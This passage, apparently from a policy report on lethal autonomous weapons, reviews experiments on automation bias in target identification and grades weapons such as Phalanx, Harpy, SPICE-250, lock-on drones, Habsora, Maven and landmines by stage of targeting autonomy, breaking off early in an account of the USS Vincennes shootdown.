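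The harm began once the machine ranked the options. Participants with the low-level aid could see every pairing on the screen and made the choice themselves, yet they still followed bad rankings. Software that ranks possible targets therefore belongs with the riskier aids in this experiment, even if it never tells anyone to attack. All three decision aids would get a 1 for decision selection on the four-grade scale, because the machine proposes and a person decides.

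Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo offer two explanations. An information aid doesn't hide the raw data, and it leaves people to judge how good each option is. A decision aid judges the options for them, and they may stop thinking of options it hasn't offered. A better display might fix the problem if hidden data cause it, but more data on the screen may do little if the cause is that people stop judging the options for themselves. The experiment changed both the visibility of the data and who judged the options, so it doesn't show which matters more.

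Whether an imperfect aid is worth having depends on how often it is wrong. Let r be the share of its answers that are right, a the user's accuracy when it is right, and b the user's accuracy when it is wrong:

Overall accuracy = ra + (1 − r)b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person working alone picks the right target 85 percent of the time. An aid raises this to 95 percent when it is right and lowers it to 40 percent when it is wrong. If the aid is right 80 percent of the time, overall accuracy is 84 percent, slightly worse than with no aid. The aid must be right about 82 percent of the time to break even. If it is right 95 percent of the time, overall accuracy is about 92 percent, and most commanders would want it. But nearly two-fifths of the remaining mistakes would come from the 5 percent of cases in which the aid is wrong, where the person would be a poor safeguard.

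Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo conclude that designers can automate information acquisition and analysis to a very high level, but should automate decision selection only to a moderate level unless the aid is perfectly reliable. This advice agrees with the 2000 model, which is unsurprising because Parasuraman co-authored the model, the 2007 experiment and its summary.

This advice is difficult to apply to weapons. Crocoll and Coury's recommendation concerned the target's identity, which is analysis in the 2000 model but decision automation in the 2007 paper. The 2007 label makes some sense, because in air defence "hostile" very nearly means "shoot". But Crocoll and Coury's experiment then compares giving people evidence with giving them a conclusion, which can come from either stage, rather than analysis with decision selection. A box on a screen marked "tank" is formally analysis, but it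 might affect the operator in much the same way as advice to fire.

Combat identification aids for soldiers are a useful test because they automate only analysis. The aid sends a signal to a possible target, and a friendly soldier's transponder answers. If nothing answers, the aid reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. In *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009), Wang, Jamieson and Hollands had 24 participants do a simulated shooting task with and without such an aid. They varied the aid's reliability and told only half of the participants how reliable it was.

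The researchers measured reliance by how much the aid's feedback shifted participants' readiness to call a target hostile. People should be readier to shoot at an "unknown" when the aid is more reliable, and participants who knew its reliability came closer to doing this than those who had to guess. Reliance correlated with participants' trust in the feedback, but not with their beliefs about the aid's reliability. So people can misuse an aid that never recommends an action, and telling them how often it is wrong helps. A stage profile should probably record whether the crew knows the error rate, because a grade for information analysis doesn't include that information.

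### The 2014 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis of 18 studies, published by Onnasch and colleagues in 2014, included the experiments by Crocoll and Coury and by Rovira and colleagues. Its main finding was that the more a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it fails. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, restates this finding and calls it the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

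The studies measured different things, such as the time people took to find a fault and the accuracy of their decisions, so the meta-analysis used rankings. Within each study, it ranked the conditions from least to most automated. A condition counted as more automated if the machine did more at a given stage, worked at a later stage, or worked at more stages. The meta-analysis then ranked the results, counting two conditions as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if the results always improve as automation rises, −1 if they always get worse, and about 0 if there is no pattern.

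| Outcome as automation rises | Studies | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants report | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on in the system and what is likely to happen next. It fell in five of the eleven studies, rose in two and showed no relation to automation in four. Performance after a breakdown got worse in five of nine studies. When the automation worked, performance improved in twelve of sixteen studies, a much more consistent result, so the benefit of automation is better established than the harm.

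The meta-analysis also proposed a boundary between analysing information and choosing an action. Six of the studies compared aids that stopped at information analysis with aids that also helped choose an action. Their average tau was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. The suggested reason is that people who choose actions themselves stay aware of the situation and can take over when they have to.

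The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from only two experiments, with taus of −0.82 and −1. The other four experiments didn't measure how people managed by hand after a breakdown. The same Berlin researchers ran both experiments, in which volunteers supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system, and two of them also co-wrote the meta-analysis. Tau also measures only consistency. A value of −1 means that performance got worse with more automation, but the drop could be large or small.

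Those two experiments are also an imperfect guide to weapons because they tested breakdowns, in which the aid stopped working and people had to do its job. When a targeting aid goes blank, the loss may be fatal for a crew under missile attack, but everyone can see it. An aid that confidently marks a bus as a launcher gives no such warning. The meta-analysis counted cases of people following wrong advice as evidence of poor situation awareness, so its figure for breakdowns is weak evidence about such cases. The evidence that wrong recommendations mislead people more than wrong information does comes from individual experiments such as Rovira's.

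None of the 18 studies compared heavy automation at an early stage with light automation at a later one. The meta-analysis could not have ranked such a pair without choosing weights for the stages, which are also needed to rank (3,3,0,0) against (0,0,3,3). It therefore does not provide the weights needed for a single autonomy score.

### Professionals in realistic simulators

Fourteen of the 18 studies used students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning examined the other four separately and found little support for the general pattern. Among air traffic controllers, automation was unrelated to any of the outcomes. Among active-duty military personnel in a futuristic simulation, it was unrelated to the two outcomes measured. Air Force personnel working on a task outside their expertise did worse with more automation even when it functioned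 (tau = −0.82). Only the study of airline pilots matched the prediction for functioning automation.

That study deserves more weight than it gets as a single tau, because it tested the boundary directly. In 2001 Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches each, in which ice built up on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a display that told them what to do about it. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots who used them did worse than pilots with no aid, and the drop in performance was particularly large with the display that gave commands. These professionals showed much the same pattern as Rovira's students.

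Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, put licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces an entire control room. The crews carried out realistic procedures at four degrees of automation, from fully manual upwards. The predicted changes in workload and in performance during failures did not appear. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Partial eta-squared, a standard measure of effect size, was 0.30 for this rise, and researchers usually call anything above 0.14 large.

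Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

1. The aid never failed. It was a computerised system that helped crews run test procedures on the plant's pressure-relief equipment, and the "failure" was a valve that would not close. One would expect a working aid to help people deal with a broken valve.
2. The measure of situation awareness asked crews which readings were important, which they might know from their training. It did not ask what the readings were at the time.
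3. The crews themselves reported more trouble staying in the loop as automation rose, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
4. There were eight crews in each condition, perhaps too few to reveal a difference.
5. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so nobody could compare it with performance during a failure.

The objection about the valve seems the strongest. The weapon equivalent would be testing whether crews over-rely on a targeting aid by giving them an aid that is always right and a missile that jams. The objection about the number of crews is also fair. In a simple comparison of the same eight crews under two conditions, an ordinary statistical test has a good chance of finding an effect only if the average change is larger than the standard deviation of that change across crews, so a moderate effect could easily be missed.

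Jamieson and Skraaning's reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), did not soften their sceptical conclusion. They saw no reason to dismiss null results as uninformative, and suspected that any such effects outside the laboratory were trivially small. They may be right about workload and skill at taking over, where the evidence from professionals is thin and mixed. They have not shown that professionals resist wrong recommendations, because their aid didn't make any. In Sarter and Schroeder's study, the aid did make wrong recommendations, and the pilots followed them.

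### The dispute between Kaber and Wickens

This exchange was part of a longer argument over whether levels of automation predict anything. Kaber, who had run several of the pooled experiments, set out the doubts in a 2018 paper. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's commentary on it, Kaber was troubled that experiments on the same levels gave inconsistent results. In Kaber's own work, for example, participants reported more workload as automation rose in a 1999 experiment with Endsley (tau = 0.80), but less in another from 2004 (tau = −0.60).

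Kaber suspected that models of the stages in a person's thinking leave out too much of what happens when people work with complex machines, including trust and teamwork. But Kaber still wanted to keep levels of automation, which are at least useful to designers who have nothing better. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) asks for descriptive accounts of how people respond to different levels, which researchers could use to build more detailed design frameworks.

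Wickens, who helped develop the 2000 model, replied to Kaber in the same journal issue. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) traces the model's origins and argues that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off can meet some of Kaber's concerns. For targeting aids, the simpler direction looks more promising, because the experiments that best support a difference between stages compared a machine that informs with one that recommends, and didn't need four or ten levels.

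Jamieson and Skraaning criticized the idea of levels more strongly than Kaber did. They thought that, after some 65 years of research on levels, the concept itself was probably at fault and refining it would not help. They cited a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration in which several airlines had started with a strict ladder of levels for cockpit automation. The airlines gave it up because pilots switch the autopilot, flight director, automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, and the combinations don't form a ladder. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, the chief software architect of a group at the oil services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone was finding levels useful, and nobody said yes.

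The airlines' experience is evidence against using a single level, but it is a fairly good argument for a profile, which can record features that vary independently. Jamieson and Skraaning anticipated this reply and warned that a separate scale for each stage could end up describing many unique arrangements without predicting anything general about them. That would be a serious failure for a designer, but an official deciding what a rule on weapons should cover can still use a description that predicts little, as long as nobody treats the grades as an estimate of how often the crew will make mistakes.

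### Advice on whether to kill

More recent experiments have tested how people respond to advice about lethal force. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave an aircraft identification task to representative samples totaling 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and could change their answer after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system.

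People's readiness to follow the AI varied with how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could leave a crew more prone to automation bias than no course would. But the experimenters could not randomly assign people's level of knowledge, so something else that goes with knowing a little about AI might explain the result.

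*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, one with students in a laboratory and one online. Participants saw a quick series of images, each with a symbol that marked it as an enemy or a civilian target. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to say which kind it was. After a robot agreed or disagreed, they could change their answer, and they then decided whether to fire a missile from a drone.

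The robot disagreed at random, so its opinion carried no information. The experimenters had also told participants that it could be wrong. In both experiments, participants reversed their judgement in most cases where the robot disagreed. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen, and participants trusted a more humanlike robot only a little more.

If someone's first judgement is right 70 percent of the time and they give way in 60 percent of disagreements, their final answer in those disagreements is right 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 46 percent of the time. This is slightly worse than tossing a coin.

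In both studies the machine gave advice about what the target was. Under the 2000 model, the aids automated information analysis and left decision selection to people. The advice still changed people's answers, and in Holbrook's experiments it also changed their decisions to kill. This casts doubt on the claim that designers can safely automate analysis to a very high level as long as a person decides. It also suggests again that giving people a conclusion matters more than which stage the conclusion belongs to. Neither study had a comparison group that received only evidence, so they can't settle the question.

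People sometimes rely too little on a machine. Douer and Meyer followed up their mathematical model with two laboratory experiments in which people classified items with the help of systems of varying ability. People's measured share in the outcomes was mostly close to what the model predicted, but those who were poor at the task and had a much better machine relied on it less than they should have and made the results worse by intervening. A rule that encourages operators to overrule the machine more often could therefore increase the number of mistaken attacks if the machine is better at identifying targets. Operators need to overrule it in the right cases, and a count of how often they do so can't show whether they chose the right ones.

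Researchers have also begun to study the aids that pilots may use with collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets that fly alongside a crewed fighter. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) look at how the accuracy of the recommendations pilots receive during complex missions affects their trust. Measuring trust is useful but can't replace measuring behaviour, because in recent work with US Army aviators, their reported trust was a poor guide to how they used automation. The aviators were more likely to comply with it when their workload was high, as a fighter pilot's would tend to be in combat.

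### From volunteers to trained crews

A student who has spent an hour with a simulator differs from a trained crew in several ways, and these differences don't all shift the results in the same direction.

Laboratory aids fail far more often than armed forces would accept. In 60 trials with an aid that is 80 percent reliable, a participant meets about 12 errors. If a fielded system made one error in every thousand classifications and a crew saw 50 classifications per shift, the crew would meet an error about once in 20 shifts. People often miss an automated system's first failure and get better at catching later ones, so an experiment with many failures may make operators look more alert than they would be in service. Rovira's finding that people coped worse with errors from the more reliable aid is consistent with this.

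Laboratory errors also tend to come at random, so participants can learn only how often they happen. Real systems are worse in some conditions than in others. A crew that has used the same thermal camera for two years may know that it works poorly just after sunrise, when rocks and vehicles are at similar temperatures, and may look more carefully then. In this respect, the experiments probably make people look more gullible than an experienced crew would be. A crew may also have its own radar picture, a radio link to troops on the ground or a memory of what drove down the road that morning. Participants in Holbrook's experiments had only a fading impression of some images, so they could reasonably think that the robot might have seen better.

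Experiments on single volunteers also leave out the organisation around the operator. An officer who rejects the machine's advice may have to explain the decision to a commander, may let a real attacker through, and may have other people checking the same target, while an online participant loses nothing by rejecting it. The overall effect of these differences is hard to guess.

Studies of professionals avoid some of these problems, but they are usually small. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2014), twelve professional pilots flew a simulator while they tracked, monitored and attacked targets. The attack consisted of identifying a target, selecting a weapon and releasing it, and was fully manual, partly automated or fully automated, depending on the condition. Tracking and monitoring stayed manual, so Hancock could also see how automating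 the attack affected the rest of a pilot's work. Twelve pilots are enough to find a large effect, but far too few to estimate how often a pilot would approve a wrong target when such errors are rare.

The experiments support the limited claim that a ranking or recommendation can pull people towards a wrong choice they would have avoided with the underlying information alone. This has happened to airline pilots as well as to students. None of the experiments gives an error rate for an air-defence crew or a drone team. To test whether the boundary lies between analysis and decision selection, researchers would have to show trained crews the same rare mistake as raw sensor data, as a label on an object, as a place in a ranked list and as advice to fire. If the label misled crews as badly as the advice did, the usual assurance that a person makes the final decision would be much less reassuring.

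## Profiles of weapons in service

How far those experiments apply to a particular weapon depends on what its crew still has to do, which a stage profile is meant to record. Real weapons are a harder test of the method because their makers keep secrets and their crews change the settings. In the profiles below, as in the missile example, each stage takes the grade of the task that most affects what the weapon hits.

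### Phalanx

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. According to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it first went to sea in 1980 and is the only deployed weapon of its class that can by itself search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, then assess the result.

In automatic mode, an engagement begins when the search radar detects an object near the ship. The computer then checks whether the object is approaching, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed lies between a lower and an upper limit. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes these three checks. An object that passes all of them counts as a threat, and the gun engages the most imminent threat first.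 A second radar tracks both the target and the stream of bullets so that the computer can bring the bullets onto the target. Once the target appears to be gone, the gun moves to the next one.

None of these checks establishes what the object is. A friendly jet flying straight at the ship at the right speed would pass all three, and Boulanin and Verbruggen note that guns of this type seldom carry equipment to interrogate an aircraft's transponder. People must therefore do much of the identifying in advance. They set the speed limits and decide when to switch to automatic mode. Crews of air-defence systems also generally enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, to mark zones where it is safe to fire.

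The machine does all four stages, so the only question is whether to grade them 2 or 3. An operator can override the gun and break off an engagement. But a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds, and the operator would have to notice a mistake and react within a fraction of that. NAVSEA, the US Navy's engineering command for ships, describes these guns as designed for responses faster than human reactions. An aircraft at 100 metres per second takes half a minute to cover the same distance, which gives an alert operator a real chance to intervene. The fairest grades are therefore (3,3,3,3) against fast targets and (2,2,2,2) against slow ones, even for the same gun in the same mode.

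The boundary is clearer for active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at tanks. Boulanin and Verbruggen found one that reacts in under a millisecond. Its crew can switch it off, but nobody can veto an individual shot.

The Phalanx also has a manual mode. The gun searches and evaluates as before, then shows a recommendation to fire, and the operator fires. Against the slow aircraft, the profile in this mode is (2,2,1,2). Only the decision grade changes, because the gun still aims itself.

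### Harpy

The Harpy is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Israel Aerospace Industries designed it to destroy air-defence radars. Before launch, people program the area and load a library of the signals that hostile radars emit. Sari points out that they also set how closely a detected signal must match one in the library.

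The munition flies to its area, circles, and listens for radar emissions. When it detects a signal, it compares the signal with the library. If the match is close enough, it dives on the source and explodes. If the radar stops transmitting first, the attack ends automatically.

The Harpy's profile is (3,3,3,3) because nobody needs to know where the enemy radars are before launch and nobody approves the dive. It can search for about two and a half hours per launch. Once it has found a target, only the enemy operator can stop it, by switching the radar off.

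The Harpy scores a 3 for analysis by matching one signal against a list, and that signal is what identifies the object as a hostile radar. A weapon that looks for tanks with a camera needs more inference, because it has to determine what an object is from its shape in an image.

Two later versions, the Harop and the Harpy NG, can also attack with an operator involved. Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop this way in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. Boulanin and Verbruggen call the arrangement "human-in-the-loop", which ordinarily means that the weapon waits for approval. But the operator they describe supervises the munition and can abort until a few seconds before impact. At decision selection, requiring approval would be a 1 and supervision with the ability to abort would be a 2. Their description doesn't settle which grade is right.

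### SPICE-250

The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael. In 2019 Rafael announced that it had added automatic target recognition based on deep learning, in which software learns from examples what a type of target looks like. Two years earlier, Boulanin and Verbruggen had found machine learning for target recognition only in experimental research.

According to Rafael, the pilot selects a target type during the flight and assigns a target to each bomb. After release, the bomb approaches the target area and compares its camera view with what the software has learned. It then picks out its target and steers into it, with or without a person supervising.

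The SPICE-250 resembles the fire-and-forget missile, but it has to recognise its target after release, whereas the missile locked on before launch, while its pilot was looking at the same aircraft. If two similar launchers are in view, the SPICE-250 could pick and hit the wrong one, whatever the pilot intended. Because recognition determines what the weapon hits, analysis gets a 3 when nobody is watching. People located and chose the target, so acquisition and decision selection get 0. The profile is (0,3,0,3), or (0,2,0,2) if a person has the video and enough time to abort.

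The 0 for acquisition is debatable, because the camera still has to find the target in the scene. A 0 seems right when the bomb searches only where people have sent it, but the case for that score weakens as the search area grows.

Rafael held that each customer should decide, in its own policy and rules of engagement, what happens if the bomb can't find its assigned target. It also described automatic selection of a secondary target as a possible upgrade. A bomb allowed to do this could find, recognise and choose an object that no person had picked, and its profile would be (3,3,3,3), the same as the Harpy's.

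Sari imagines a weapon like the SPICE-250 searching an area for both air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranking what it finds and dividing the attack among them. The scenario is a useful legal hypothetical, but it is not evidence that anyone uses the SPICE-250 in this way.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

Operators fly most small attack drones in Ukraine by video link, which tends to fail near the target, where jamming is strong and a low-flying drone loses its line of sight to the operator. Both sides have responded by automating the end of the flight. In July 2025, the drone software company Auterion announced a Pentagon contract to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. The operator of a Russian Lancet munition assigns and supervises the mission, and the weapon can home in on the selected target during its final dive.

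In a typical attack with lock-on, the operator flies the drone, searches through its camera, recognises a vehicle and marks it on the screen. Software then follows the marked patch of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it, whether or not the link to the operator still works.

The drone's operator finds, recognises and chooses the target, so the first three grades are 0. Steering gets a 2 while the link works, because the operator can take back control, and a 3 once the link is lost. Enemy jamming can therefore change the grade in mid-flight. If a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses its link 500 metres from the target, nobody can correct it for the last 25 seconds. If the target vehicle passes close to another one, the tracker may jump to the wrong vehicle. It is safer to grade the drone on the assumption that the link will fail, which gives (0,0,0,3), the same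 profile as the fire-and-forget missile.

This profile may not last long. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes an industry that trains small models on small datasets, so that they run on cheap onboard chips and developers can retrain them quickly as conditions change. The training images can come from a company's own battlefield operations or from social media, and the military can let firms train on selected parts of its larger collection. CSIS also discusses handing target recognition to software on the drone, which would change the profile without visibly changing the drone's exterior. If that software outlines possible vehicles and the operator picks one, the profile becomes (0,1,0,3). If the software is also allowed to look for a new vehicle after losing the first, the profile becomes (3,3,3,3).

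### Habsora and Maven

For Habsora and Maven, activation comes only when a person orders a strike with some other weapon.

Analysts can correct the labels that Maven puts on images. When people use it only for labelling, it gets 2 for acquisition, 2 for analysis and 0 for the remaining stages. Habsora reportedly also suggests targets, which raises decision selection to 1 and gives (2,2,1,0). Outsiders don't know whether Habsora's users require an analyst to confirm every identification from independent evidence. If they do, its grade for analysis should drop to 1.

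The acquisition grade of 2 applies only to objects the software presents. For anything it filters out, such as signs that a family has moved into a building, the grade is effectively 3.

The final 0 is also a little misleading, because an officer who accepts a suggestion from Habsora may order an attack with a bomb that guides itself to the coordinates. The software then has the profile (2,2,1,0), but the attack has the profile (2,2,1,3), which is the one needed to explain how the building was hit.

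Public information about particular strikes rarely shows which stages of targeting the software carried out. The United States said it carried out a series of strikes in February 2024 with Maven's assistance. According to Drone Wars' *Killing By Code*, Airwars and the *Independent* later revealed that the US had accepted that these strikes killed a civilian. But "assistance" could mean that the software found the target, labelled a building an analyst had already found, or helped to assess the damage afterwards. Without knowing which, outsiders cannot tell whether the software contributed to that death.

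### Landmines

A landmine follows a single rule. In Boulanin and Verbruggen's version, it detonates if the weight on it is between a lower and an upper limit. Setting the lower limit well above a person's weight makes it an anti-tank mine, but it will also explode under other heavy vehicles, such as a bus.

People choose where to place the mine and how much weight triggers it, and its profile of (3,3,3,3) covers everything after that. Information analysis scores a 3 because the weight threshold separates what sets off the mine from what doesn't, and nobody can correct that sorting. One could argue for a dash at this stage instead, because nothing identifies the victim.

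### The profiles compared

The last column shows how the American directive would probably classify each case.

| System and mode | Stage profile | What people fixed before activation | American label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, automatic, slow aircraft | (2,2,2,2) | Mode, speed limits, safe zones | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| Phalanx, automatic, fast missile | (3,3,3,3) | Mode, speed limits, safe zones | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
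| Phalanx, manual, slow aircraft | (2,2,1,2) | Speed limits, safe zones, the decision to fire | Semi-autonomous |
| Harpy | (3,3,3,3) | Area, signal library, closeness of match | Autonomous |
| SPICE-250, assigned target, nobody watching | (0,3,0,3) | The target, its type, learned description | Semi-autonomous |
| SPICE-250, free to choose another target | (3,3,3,3) | Target type, learned description, rules for switching | Autonomous |
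| Drone with lock-on, link lost | (0,0,0,3) | The individual vehicle | Semi-autonomous |
| Maven, labelling only | (2,2,0,0) | Everything about the strike | Not a weapon system |
| Habsora, software alone | (2,2,1,0) | Everything about the strike | Not a weapon system |
| Habsora with a self-guiding bomb | (2,2,1,3) | The target and its coordinates | Covers the bomb only |
| Landmine | (3,3,3,3) | Place, trigger weight | Exempt |

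The profiles are most useful for semi-autonomous weapons, because they show differences that the label leaves out. The label covers the Phalanx in manual mode, the SPICE-250 with an assigned target and the drone with lock-on, because a person makes the choice in each case. But the Phalanx operator relies on a machine's finding that something is a threat, and the SPICE-250's pilot relies on the bomb to recognise the chosen target, while the drone's operator has seen and recognised the vehicle without help. If one of these weapons hits the wrong thing, investigators should start with the threat evaluation for the Phalanx, the trained recogniser for the SPICE-250, and the operator or the tracker for the drone.

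The directive also exempts mines, so the systems outside it, including software that only recommends, range from (2,2,0,0) to (3,3,3,3).

The profiles are much worse at distinguishing the weapons that worry people most. Four of the eleven rows have the profile (3,3,3,3), but the weapons in them have little else in common. The Phalanx protects a ship within the range of its gun, and its magazine holds about 21 seconds of fire. The Harpy searches for hours, but only for radars. The freed SPICE-250 relies on a learned picture of what a vehicle looks like. The mine may lie in the ground for decades and explode under anyone. The differences that make one of these weapons more acceptable than another are in the third column of the table, not in the profiles in the second.

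The grades also don't record how long a person has to decide, or how long they actually take. Habsora with a guided bomb gets (2,2,1,3) and the Phalanx in manual mode gets a similar (2,2,1,2), since in both a machine finds and labels something and a person agrees to attack it. But the Phalanx operator has seconds to decide, while the officer using Habsora may have hours or days to look for other evidence. If the officer takes only twenty seconds, the two cases really are similar.

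### Surveys of many weapons

*The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (Conn, 2016) describes a dataset that the political scientist Heather Roff built after the ICRC asked for better information about weapons already in use. It covers 284 deployed systems from the major manufacturers of Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany, and records which of about 20 capabilities each one has, such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing.

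Roff then combined the answers into three indices. Self-mobility is the ability to move unaided, self-direction concerns the identification of targets, and self-determination covers setting goals, planning and communicating. Most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two, and few had any self-determination. The indices form a kind of profile, and they capture movement, which the four stages largely ignore. A drone that flies itself home but leaves all targeting to its pilot would score 0 at all four stages. The weakness of the indices is that they rely on yes-or-no answers, so a gun that fires by itself gets the same answer whether its crew has a minute to stop it or no time at all.

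SIPRI's survey followed in 2017 and is still the best known. Boulanin and Verbruggen deliberately looked for autonomy in particular functions and avoided ranking whole systems. By April 2017 their dataset held 381 systems from twelve countries, of which 175 were armed, 195 were unarmed and 11 were unclear. They had finished development in 225 cases and were still in development in 131, so a count from the dataset is not a count of weapons in service. It covered five areas:

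| Area | Systems with some autonomy |
|---|---|
| Mobility | 277 |
| Targeting | 154 |
| Intelligence | 56 |
| Working with other systems or troops | 55 |
| Monitoring or maintaining themselves | 42 |

Of the 154 targeting systems, 49 could engage targets without an operator's direct involvement, and most of them protected ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. Another 50 only helped an operator decide, and 24 were surveillance systems that were unarmed or, in one case, of unknown status. The remaining 31, mostly air-defence systems, helped operators with targets, but it is unclear whether they could fire by themselves.

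On the four-grade scale, the 50 decision aids would get at most a 1 for decision selection, and the 49 would get a 2 or a 3. The published counts don't support a more detailed profile, because "targeting" covers most of the four stages, from identifying an object to attacking it. Boulanin and Verbruggen also left out guided munitions because mapping them would have required a separate study, so the SPICE-250 and the fire-and-forget missile would both have fallen outside the survey.

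The counts are outdated because they predate the mass use of cheap attack drones. At the time, the known offensive weapons that could find and attack targets by themselves were loitering munitions, and only four of them, all Israeli, were operational.

Later datasets are narrower than SIPRI's survey, which covers all types of weapon. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) covers 24 loitering munitions from around the world. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, the report that draws on the catalogue, adds a study of how armed forces used such weapons in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. Drone Wars has since compiled a dataset of British military AI programmes. None of these gives a grade for each of the four stages.

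### What outsiders can't see

Public information may not be enough to grade a weapon's autonomy. SIPRI's survey lists 130 armed systems with some autonomy in targeting. Two specialists spent a year on the project and tried to find at least three independent sources for each system, but for 31 of them, nearly a quarter, they could not establish whether target recognition was connected to automatic fire control. This uncertainty affects single labels as well as profiles, since the American definition of "autonomous" depends on whether a weapon can fire unaided.

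Even good sources may describe only what a weapon could do, while its autonomy in use can depend on how it is configured. One example is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret that detects people with cameras and heat sensors. Its maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to carry out the whole targeting process unaided. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the company added two other modes because prospective customers worried about mistakes. In one, a person supervises and can override the gun. In the other, the operator has to enter a password before the gun can fire and then give the command to shoot. DODAAM said that all its customers used the password mode, but an inspector could not confirm this by looking at the turret, because the gun and cameras are the same in all three modes.

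Watts and Bode raise the same difficulty about loitering munitions. They could not say which automated features armed forces had put into service, because a weapon may have features that its owners never use and rules of engagement are mostly secret. They also found that public accounts of autonomy were often vague and sometimes contradictory.

Manufacturers have reasons to overstate or understate autonomy in these accounts. Kayser (2021) observes in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* that some companies advertise autonomy as a sign of innovation, while others stress human decisions because they are aware of the political debate. Israel Aerospace Industries does both with its Mini Harpy. It says that the operator watches a video feed and can stop an attack up to the last moment, but it also offers a "fully autonomous" option. Kayser could not establish what that option involves, but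 thinks it most likely means attacking without human approval. If so, the Mini Harpy has two profiles, roughly (2,2,1,2) and (3,3,3,3).

Claims about performance need even more caution than claims about modes. Kongsberg has said that its Naval Strike Missile has almost no chance of attacking a civilian ship by mistake. Rafael is the main source for how its SPICE-250 recognises targets. These companies may be right, but they are selling the weapons, and they don't publish the tests that would let anyone check. Independent sources can be weak too. The three Phalanx checks come from an article that Boulanin and Verbruggen cite from NavWeaps, a reference website about naval weapons. The checks are plausible and fit the Navy's general description, but they are not an official specification.

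Attacks that involve several machines are probably the hardest to grade. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a British research project in which a larger drone would identify a target and hand it over to a much smaller one. Suppose the larger drone finds and identifies vehicles with no human check, which gives it a profile of (3,3,0,0), and the smaller one attacks any vehicle handed to it, which gives it (0,0,3,3). Graded separately, each drone leaves half of the stages to somebody else, but their combined profile is (3,3,3,3), with no person involved at any stage. The profile therefore has to cover the whole attack, from the first search to the explosion, even when the machines belong to different services or are made by different companies.

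Where public sources don't settle a grade, the profile should give a range, such as "1 to 3" for decision selection in SIPRI's 31 unclear systems, and name the kind of source behind it. SIPRI's dataset already uses a colour code to show how reliable its information is. But a profile full of ranges won't support a firm judgement about a foreign weapon. Only the armed forces that own the weapon can fill one in properly, because they know the software, the settings and the orders their crews follow. Profiles are therefore likely to be more useful as a form that governments must complete when they review a weapon than as a way for outsiders to find out what it does.

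## What accidents show about the stage that failed

Official investigations of serious accidents are outsiders' best source on how a weapon and its crew divided the work. Investigators can get the recordings, question the crew and look at the settings, and they usually publish part of what they find. Unlike an ordinary profile, an accident profile needs to record the stage at which the error arose and the later stage at which somebody could have caught it.

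### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system, which connects a long-range radar to computers, displays and missiles, recorded sensor data that investigators could compare with what the crew remembered. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) covers the seven minutes between first detection and the captain's decision to fire.

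1. The airliner took off late from Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield. Standing guidance told American ships to label every aircraft from Iran as unknown and assumed to be an enemy.
2. An operator challenged the aircraft with identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which queries an aircraft's transponder. A reply came back in a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and the operator announced an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The operator had left the equipment set to the distance of the airfield, where it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground.
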